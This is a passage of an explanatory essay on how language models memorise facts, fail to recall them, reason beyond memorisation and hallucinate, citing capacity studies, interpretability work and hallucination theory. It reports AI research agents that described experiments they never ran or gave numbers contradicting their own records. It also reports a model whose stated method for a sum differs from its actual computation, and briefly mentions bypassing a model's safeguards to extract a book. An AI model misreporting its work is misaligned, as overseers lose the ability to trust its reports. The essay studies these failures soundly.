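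The estimate comes with conditions. The models had at most half a billion parameters, so applying it to 117 billion is an extrapolation of more than two hundredfold. The training text contained only the facts of interest, and the model met each of them 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. Changing the conditions changes the result considerably:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | At 117 billion parameters |
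|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 29 GB |
| 100 exposures to each fact | 1 | 15 GB |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 10 GB |

Models whose feed-forward layers are split into experts stored about 1.3 times less factual information. Both this reduction and the one from compression matter for gpt-oss-120b, whose download averages about 4.5 bits per parameter. Applying both would leave a capacity of about 8 gigabytes, but nobody has tested the combination at that size. OpenAI also did part of the training with compressed weights, which may limit the loss from compression.

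Junk text can do more damage than either. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity to store useful facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a marker such as a website's name at the start of the useful passages reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, because the model learned which sources were worth storing.

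The experiments showed that attention layers can store facts too. Models without feed-forward layers reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. At 100 exposures, removing those layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

Other estimates are of the same order. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to infer the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, compares the 2-bit figure with a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 53 gigabytes for 117 billion parameters. It also cites a more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Models probably have enough capacity to store the contents of an encyclopedia, but not every fact that someone has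 written down.

### Empty shelves or lost keys

A model may answer wrongly because a fact is missing from its weights, or because the fact is there but the question didn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these two cases apart. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each, and collected over 4 million graded responses from 13 models made by Google and OpenAI.

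One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and either asked it to continue the text or added a question. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without the article. Two were direct questions asking who the bassist was, and two were reverse questions that gave Paterson's name and asked for the band.

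Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question *q* was

g(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A fact counted as encoded if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that included the article's opening, and as known only if the grade was above 0.5 on all four questions that omitted the opening. The researchers measured encoding with thinking turned off, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. They measured recall with and without thinking.

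The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% without thinking (26–34% in the paper's results section) and 11–12% even with thinking, so most of their failures were in recall. Smaller models more often lacked the facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the larger models couldn't recall many of the additional facts they had stored.

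Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. It also made these models' answers to the same question more consistent, whereas more varied guessing should have made them less consistent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored. This is plausible because a few remarks about Scottish bands of the 1980s in the thinking could bring the context closer to the text from which the model learned the fact. Merely prompting a model to reason step by step was less reliable, and it made the Gemma models less consistent.

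The definition of encoding has weaknesses, though, because it depends on the model's behaviour rather than an inspection of its weights. The article's opening supplies around 100 words of related detail, so some correct completions may be good guesses, even though the researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the opening. A model may also have stored a fact that neither task reveals.

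A more serious problem is that the two standards are unequal. Encoding requires one success out of two, while recall requires four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would "encode" 99% of facts and "know" only 66%, even though the tasks were equally difficult. Real results on the four questions are surely correlated, which makes this effect smaller. There is also direct evidence that the effect doesn't explain the whole gap between encoding and recall, since GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions on 17% of the facts it had encoded. Still, the reported gap probably overstates how often an ordinary user's single question would fail.

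The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the 95–98% figure does not show how much a model has stored from obscure web pages. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so current ones may recall more.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models have long done worse on obscure subjects. In Gemini 3 Pro, this came more from failing to recall facts than from not having stored them, which was the usual explanation. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones directly and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

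*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives an account closer to the traditional one. It tested models on scholarly references and found that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve:

Quality ≈ σ(*a* log *N* + *b* log *F* + *c*)

*N* is the number of parameters, *F* measures how much the training data contains about the topic, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in a template with invented details. At the top, they recall nearly everything and extra size makes little difference. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation among 16 models (R² = 0.599), leaving about 40% unexplained. It suggests that a larger model mainly improves recall of less popular topics.

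The paper attributes the errors to fitting unevenly distributed knowledge into limited space. But it measured what models recalled without separately testing what they had stored, so weak recall could produce much the same curve. Weak recall may also explain the errors on some material and limited space the errors on other material. Even a little-read Wikipedia article probably appears several times in the training data, whereas many academic papers appear in very few places. Facts that appear only once raise a separate statistical problem, covered later.

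Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on the direction of the question. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to give A when asked about B, which they named the reversal curse. A simple explanation is that when the training text always names a band before its bassist, the loss directly rewards predicting the bassist from the band, but never the reverse.

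In the WikiProfile results, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts encoded in its weights when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse questions. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. When given four options, models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

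The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. The options for the reverse question include "Love and Money", so the model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which requires only the association in the direction it learned. Either way, a user who gets no useful answer to a reverse question can try naming candidates and asking about each.

### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

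In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) deliberately created the gap between storage and recall. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw these facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other saw them in five forms, including questions, commands and "Capital of A: B". Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new countries, with every fact written as a statement.

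The two copies did equally well at completing "The capital of X is" for the new countries, at 99.5% and 99.7%. The researchers then used a list format that neither copy had seen in training, "- Capital of X:". The copy trained only on statements got 0.0% right, and the other got 97.7%. Training the statements-only copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference.

Practice with the forms improved accuracy, and the content of that practice mattered much less. Accuracy on the list format for capitals reached 90% after practice on currencies, and 64% even after practice on capitals paired with the wrong countries. The difference seems to lie in the vector just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues copied that vector from a successful statement prompt into the failing list prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%.

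The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the facts were fictional. A commercial chatbot has been trained on questions in a huge number of forms, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording their questions. The small-model experiment does show that a model can learn a fact almost perfectly and still completely fail to answer questions about it. It also suggests one way post-training could improve factual answers without adding facts.

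Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and examined the cases where the model didn't rank the first token of the right answer highest. They used three decoding methods to check whether that token stood out in the middle layers from other plausible answers, such as other people's birthplaces when the question asked where someone was born. It did in 23–43% of these failures, depending on the model and method, compared with 10–15% for a control decoder trained on random labels.

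So a model can contain a detectable trace of the right answer and still write a different one. But the three methods often disagreed about which failures fit this description, and all three agreed on only 10–16%. A decodable token is also limited evidence, because later layers may discard it for good reason, and its presence doesn't show that the model in any sense believed the answer.

What decides the first token is the margin between two final scores:

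Margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival.

When the researchers raised the correct token's support to the level typical of correct answers, that token ranked first in 83–92% of failures. This doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, because the method required knowing the answer in advance and worked at least as well when the answer had not been decodable. Only 31–38% of the full answers were correct, since a correct first token did not guarantee a correct answer.

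A model sometimes answered a question correctly with one prompt layout and wrongly with another. Copying the internal vector from the successful prompt into the later layers of the failing one restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, while a vector from a different question did so in at most 12%. In those cases, at least, the model could produce the fact, but the layout of the prompt interfered.

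### Passages stored word for word

Models store some text as well as facts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of a book, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

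Such results are not typical of a model's training text. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but had not memorised most of the books they tested. Famous books appear online in many copies and quotations, and training on each repetition can further raise the probability of the exact next token.

These findings qualify OpenAI's statement that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. The statement is right about the training data as a whole, because the weights are far too small to hold it all. But a novel takes up less than a megabyte, so 29 gigabytes could easily hold a few thousand. The weights can make each word of a memorised book so probable after the previous one that the model writes out most of the book, even though they contain no readable file of it.

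Courts have disagreed about whether that amounts to a copy. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation, over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that the models' parameters contained the lyrics, since simple prompts could bring them out, and that this was reproduction under copyright law. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because the model did not store or reproduce the works it was trained on. The courts applied different laws and had different evidence, since the Munich court was shown recognisable lyrics. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither establishes how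 much text any other model has memorised.

A model can also memorize a passage word for word without being able to use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li point to earlier experiments in which models saw each invented biography in only one wording. The models could recite the biographies but could answer almost no questions about the people in them. Models trained on varied wordings of the same facts could answer such questions. A chatbot may therefore be able to continue an article that contains the answer to a question and still get the question wrong.

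## What a model can work out beyond what it has memorised

People often call language models "pattern-based". The term applies to everything a model learns in training, but it doesn't specify what the patterns can do. A list of sums and a procedure for adding are both patterns, but only the procedure gives the right answer to a sum that nobody has written down.

### Parrots and photocopies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against reading much into a model's output. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

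They start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as strings of words, with meanings. A model's training data contains only the forms, so they conclude that the model cannot learn the meanings from it. Readers supply the meanings themselves, because people make sense of speech by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and do so from habit even when there is no speaker. Bender and colleagues also cite experiments in which removing accidental cues from tests of language understanding showed that models had been relying on them.

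The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) begins *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* with a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing one copy of any patches that looked alike. It copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres and labelled all three 14.13. The print was sharp, so nothing looked wrong. Chiang compares a language model to a copy of the web compressed to 1% of its size, with plausible text filling the gaps. That ratio is realistic for a model like gpt-oss-120b.

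Chiang also considered whether compression could amount to understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3 hadn't worked out those rules. It got nearly all two-digit sums right but only about 10% of five-digit ones, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1.

Both arguments concern models from before 2023. Chiang wrote that the analogy would no longer hold if models produced text as good as the text they learned from, and suggested that one sign of this would be a company's willingness to train new models on model-written text. OpenAI increasingly does this, but it only partly meets Chiang's condition, because a company can discard the bad samples first.

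Test scores cannot settle the part of the parrot argument about intentions, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still classes language models as machines for generating synthetic media. The claim that models only stitch linguistic forms together is easier to test. If it is right, a model answering a question should not use an intermediate idea that is not in the question.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

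Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such an intermediate idea in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have given this answer whether it had memorised a similar sentence or gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

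To tell these apart, the researchers trained a second network to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. It represents their activity with 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others, dropped those with little effect on the answer, and grouped the rest by hand. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" more directly.

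This chain describes the stand-in network, so the researchers tested it by changing the features' activity in Claude itself:

| Change inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The prompt still said Dallas when the model answered "Sacramento", so a memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain that answer. The model combined two relations, from city to state and from state to capital, and changing the state changed the capital. The swap also shows how an error could arise. If the model got the state wrong, it would give the wrong capital, and the reply would not name the mistaken state.

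Another experiment is relevant to the argument about form and meaning. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used much of the same internal machinery in all three. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The words for "small" in these languages have no tokens in common, so the shared features must represent something more abstract than the words. Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Whether such features count as meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. They do not connect the word "hot" to a sensation, but they make "sequences of linguistic forms" a poor description of what the model is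 combining.

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. It takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. The published cases therefore prove that such mechanisms exist, but don't establish how often a model uses them. The chain from Dallas to Austin probably also leaves out a good deal, since Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found in 2026 that models can recall most single facts by more than one route.

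### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues expected that a model writing one token at a time would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line of verse. They gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so the model was building the line towards a particular ending. The same kind of intervention at any other token did not change the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, a poem about rain continued "And all the world is wet and green."

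This planning is compatible with generating one token at a time. The model hasn't output any of the next line yet, but attention lets every later position use the vectors calculated at the line break. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed it.

The researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. Claude had not memorised the sum, and it did not use the method taught in school. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model learns to explain sums from people's explanations, but it learns to do them through whatever changes to its weights reduce its prediction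 errors in training, so its explanation is not a reliable record of the calculation.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in some unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model appeared to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. A model may therefore calculate the year in a reference it generates, and can get it right even if it has never memorised that reference.

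### Calculating over many passes

Each pass through a model uses a fixed number of layers, 36 in gpt-oss-120b, so a single pass can't complete a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform. Thinking gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which starts again at the first layer. Over 1,000 tokens of thinking, the model runs through its 36 layers 1,000 times, for a total of 36,000 layer computations in sequence.

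Addition shows why this helps. In 48,217 + 36,594, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the column to its right. A model that answers immediately has to settle that carry before it writes anything, because it writes the leading digits first. With room to think, it can start from the right:

- 7 + 4 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1.
- 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1.
- 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8.
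- 8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
- 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so write 8.

The answer is 84,811. Each line needs only a small sum and the carry from the line before, which is still in the context. GPT-3 therefore struggled with five-digit numbers partly because it had to answer without writing out the steps.

The extra passes help only if the model writes useful intermediate steps. Pretraining teaches it to write steps like those people publish, which often leave out false starts and checks. OpenAI says this kind of learning broadens a model's knowledge, while training a model to produce a chain of thought before it replies helps with complex problems in science and logic.

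Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the main way to train such thinking. The developer needs a large set of problems and a program that can grade the results, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. In one widely used version, the weights then change in proportion to

Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log p(attempt *i*)

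Here *rᵢ* is the grade of attempt *i*, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and *r̄* is the average grade of all the attempts. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a push of 0.75 towards being more probable and each wrong one gets a push of 0.25 towards being less probable.

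The formula contains no human text for the model to copy. In pretraining, a textbook solution makes the model more likely to produce each word the author wrote, whereas here any sequence of tokens that ends in the right answer becomes more likely. A model can therefore learn to favour methods that are rare in published solutions, such as trying an approach and abandoning it. But if all eight attempts fail, every grade equals the average and the weights don't change, so the model must already solve a problem occasionally to learn from it. A program that grades only the final answer also gives a lucky guess the same grade as a sound argument.

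### A proof that no source contained

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Waves can focus intensely at one point, but the conjecture holds that they can't do so for long, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that the new proof covers every dimension and depends on an auxiliary equation constructed for the purpose. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version for the proof checker Lean the next day.

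No page on the web contained this proof, so the models cannot have looked it up or memorised it. It is also not just an imitation of earlier proofs that looks right, because Lean accepted it. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a single false step, however plausible, would have led it to reject the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

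OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also includes a result that is even harder to explain as imitation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture that limits how fast any algorithm can solve a basic type of logic puzzle. Computer scientists generally believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. OpenAI's system disproved it, again with a proof in Lean. A model that echoed the majority of its training text, as one does when it names Canberra, would have said the hypothesis was probably true.

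These results don't show that an ordinary chat reply involves similar work, but an elaborate research setup isn't always necessary. In May 2026, another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot.

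Models do seem to reach many of their new results by recombining known methods. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses an AI proof about how quickly players' odds shrink when they must win many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and the AI proof extends that result using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew collectively. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, found something similar when AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. Some of this work can fairly be described as "stitching together", but it isn't done "haphazardly".

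### What thinking cannot supply

A model that has learned the definitions and axioms behind a theorem has everything it needs to derive it, at least in principle. It can't derive a stranger's birthday, even though a birthday is much easier to state than the local smoothing conjecture, because nothing else it knows about the person determines the date. If the date is in neither its weights nor its context, its chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 365, even after ten thousand tokens of reasoning.

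Sums and birthdays also differ in how much a model has to store. There are 81 quintillion ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model could memorise the sums of, but the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying are enough to work out any of them. Birthdays have no such rule, so each one takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) to store, and a million of them take a million times as much. Reinforcement learning doesn't change this, because rewarding a model for getting one person's birthday right could teach it that date but wouldn't help it with anyone else's.

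Chiang's photocopier analogy still works well for arbitrary facts like these. The weights keep some and lose others, and the model can fill a gap with a made-up date that looks as precise as a real one. Thinking can help the model recall a fact that is in its weights but that it misses when asked directly, as the WikiProfile results showed, but it can't restore a fact that is missing. The next section covers the statistical question of how often a model should be expected to get such facts wrong.

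Many questions require both memorised facts and inference. A model can work out the capital of the state containing Dallas, but only if it has learned that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It can work out the year of a journal volume if it has learned the year of the first one. It might infer the rough date and subject of Adam Kalai's dissertation from the rest of his career in computer science, which may be why ChatGPT got close on both. But the question asked for the exact title, which can't be inferred.

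### Where nobody can check the answer

Training a model on tasks that a program can grade most directly improves its performance on tasks of that kind. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between models' performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kapoor's team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper, and the papers' original authors judged the results. It ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a respectable literature review, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early, seldom went back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently.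 Two papers are a small sample, and some researchers blame the software around the model for part of the failure.

A larger test gave a similar result. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at American national laboratories had chosen the directions for these follow-ups from their own unpublished work. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the scientists' conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains.

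Together with the 86% in Xuan's test, where each problem came with a score to improve, these results are strong evidence that the gap exists. They are weaker evidence on whether it is growing, because each covers different models at one point in time, judged by a different standard. The boundary of what a program can check is also moving. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research-level problems was hard to establish without expert review. By October, its models were putting proofs into Lean within a day, which lets a program check more of mathematics.

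For most of what people ask a chatbot, there is no tool that checks answers the way Lean checks proofs, so the parrot argument still largely applies. Bender and colleagues warned that readers treat fluent text as if someone were accountable for its truth. Of the 135 papers in Welleck's test, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

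## Why a model trained on true text still produces falsehoods

When a birthday is missing from a model's weights and the model can't infer it, the model can only guess or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. On this account, the many errors on the web, which people often blame for the guesses, are not the only cause.

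The claim that a model trained on true text still produces falsehoods needs a proof, because some possible models never err. One answers "I don't know" to everything, and another repeats a training document picked at random. Both fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of real text, including text the model hasn't seen. A model that matched those probabilities exactly wouldn't err either, but learning them would take an impossibly large amount of text. The proof covers models that do the task well with a limited amount of text.

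### Using the model as a judge

A model that never produces a falsehood must in effect classify every statement it could produce as true or false, so generating only true statements should be at least as hard as classifying them. Kalai and colleagues make this argument precise by using the generating model as a classifier.

1. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as sentences that give someone's birthday, and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The training text contains only valid statements.
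2. Set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, as common in the test as in real text, and half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Look up the probability that the model would write each item. If it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count the model's verdict as "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
4. Compare the model's mistakes on the test with the errors in its own writing.

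The comparison gives a lower limit on the errors in its writing:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold, add up the probabilities the model gives them, and do the same with their probabilities in real text. The gap between the two totals is δ.

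To prove this, suppose the model puts a false statement above the threshold. The model writes that statement with probability above 1/|E|, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test mistakes.

Suppose the true statements that the model puts below the threshold make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model also places about 20% of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of that can go to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest has to go to false statements.

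The limit is only informative if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would lower its loss, so a model trained to a minimum has already made that correction. This is a weak form of calibration, because even a model that has learned nothing and gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

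### A hundred birthdays

Suppose a base model has learned the birthdays of 80 out of 100 people, and its training text doesn't mention the other 20. Ignoring leap years, a question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know." The training text always answers such questions with a date.

For each of the 20 unknown people, a calibrated model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used to classify statements as true or false, it rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the whole test. This puts the lower limit on its error rate when generating answers at 2 × 10% − 2/364 − 0, or about 19.5%. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because it occasionally guesses right.

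Two other models with the same knowledge show what calibration contributes:

| Reply about the 20 unknown people | Test mistakes | δ | Lower limit | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates spread evenly over the year | 10% | 0% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" every time | 10% | 20% | none | 0% |
| "1 January" every time | 10% | 20% | none | 19.9% |

The model that abstains makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because in 20% of cases it gives a reply that never appears in the training text. The model that always outputs "1 January" is equally miscalibrated and is wrong as often as the calibrated one. A model that gives up calibration can therefore avoid errors, but it won't necessarily do so.

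Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, extends the proof to text with any number of these answers. If people answered "I don't know" to half of such questions, a calibrated model would do the same about half of the time and guess the rest of the time. It would copy how often people abstain, regardless of what it had learned itself.

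The three wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday look like guesses of this kind. Three guesses spread evenly over the year would all be wrong about 99% of the time. The trial illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem, which is about base models. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, and the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

### Facts that appear once

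A method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a training set, even though nobody can list them. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because if any one sighting is set aside, its species is new exactly when it doesn't appear among the other 99, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings.

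The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model would give dates for them anyway, and nearly all would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. That figure assumes people come up as often in questions as they do in the text. The error rate should be higher for a user who asks mainly about obscure people and lower for one who asks about celebrities.

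In this result, the facts a model saw once are used only to estimate how many it never saw. The result does not mean that the model gets the once-seen facts wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal calibrated model that memorises every date it reads, even after a single mention, and still errs at almost exactly the once-seen rate. Real models should do worse, since a fact usually has to appear many times before a model learns it.

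The supplement's proof depends on the fact that a model's weights can't reflect a date that never appeared in its training text. One can therefore imagine drawing that date at random after training has finished. As a judge of such dates, the model can do no better than a coin toss. In full, the result holds with at least 99% probability and reads

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the once-seen rate, *N* is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. With perfect calibration and a once-seen rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion training examples but less than 8% for a million. So "at least 20%" is a fair summary only for very large training sets.

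Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the first version of this result, which did not include questions or abstentions. One example is a post saying where a woman ate a tuna sandwich one Tuesday and why she chose it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will describe lunches that never happened. If half of all such posts appeared only once in the training text, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it described.

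The theory does not explain errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training text. Almost no country capitals appear there only once, and models rarely get them wrong. Published books and articles also tend to be mentioned in several places, so Kalai and Vempala concluded that invented references probably have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of statements seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models wrote rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could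 stay so far below the once-seen share without contradicting the theorem.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about those facts and cut its false statements by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. The experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size, because the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested, reviewed the paper for the journal.

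### Other sources of error

Real training text isn't all true, and a base model that predicts it well will repeat common misconceptions. It will also repeat statements that were true when written but are now out of date. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories.

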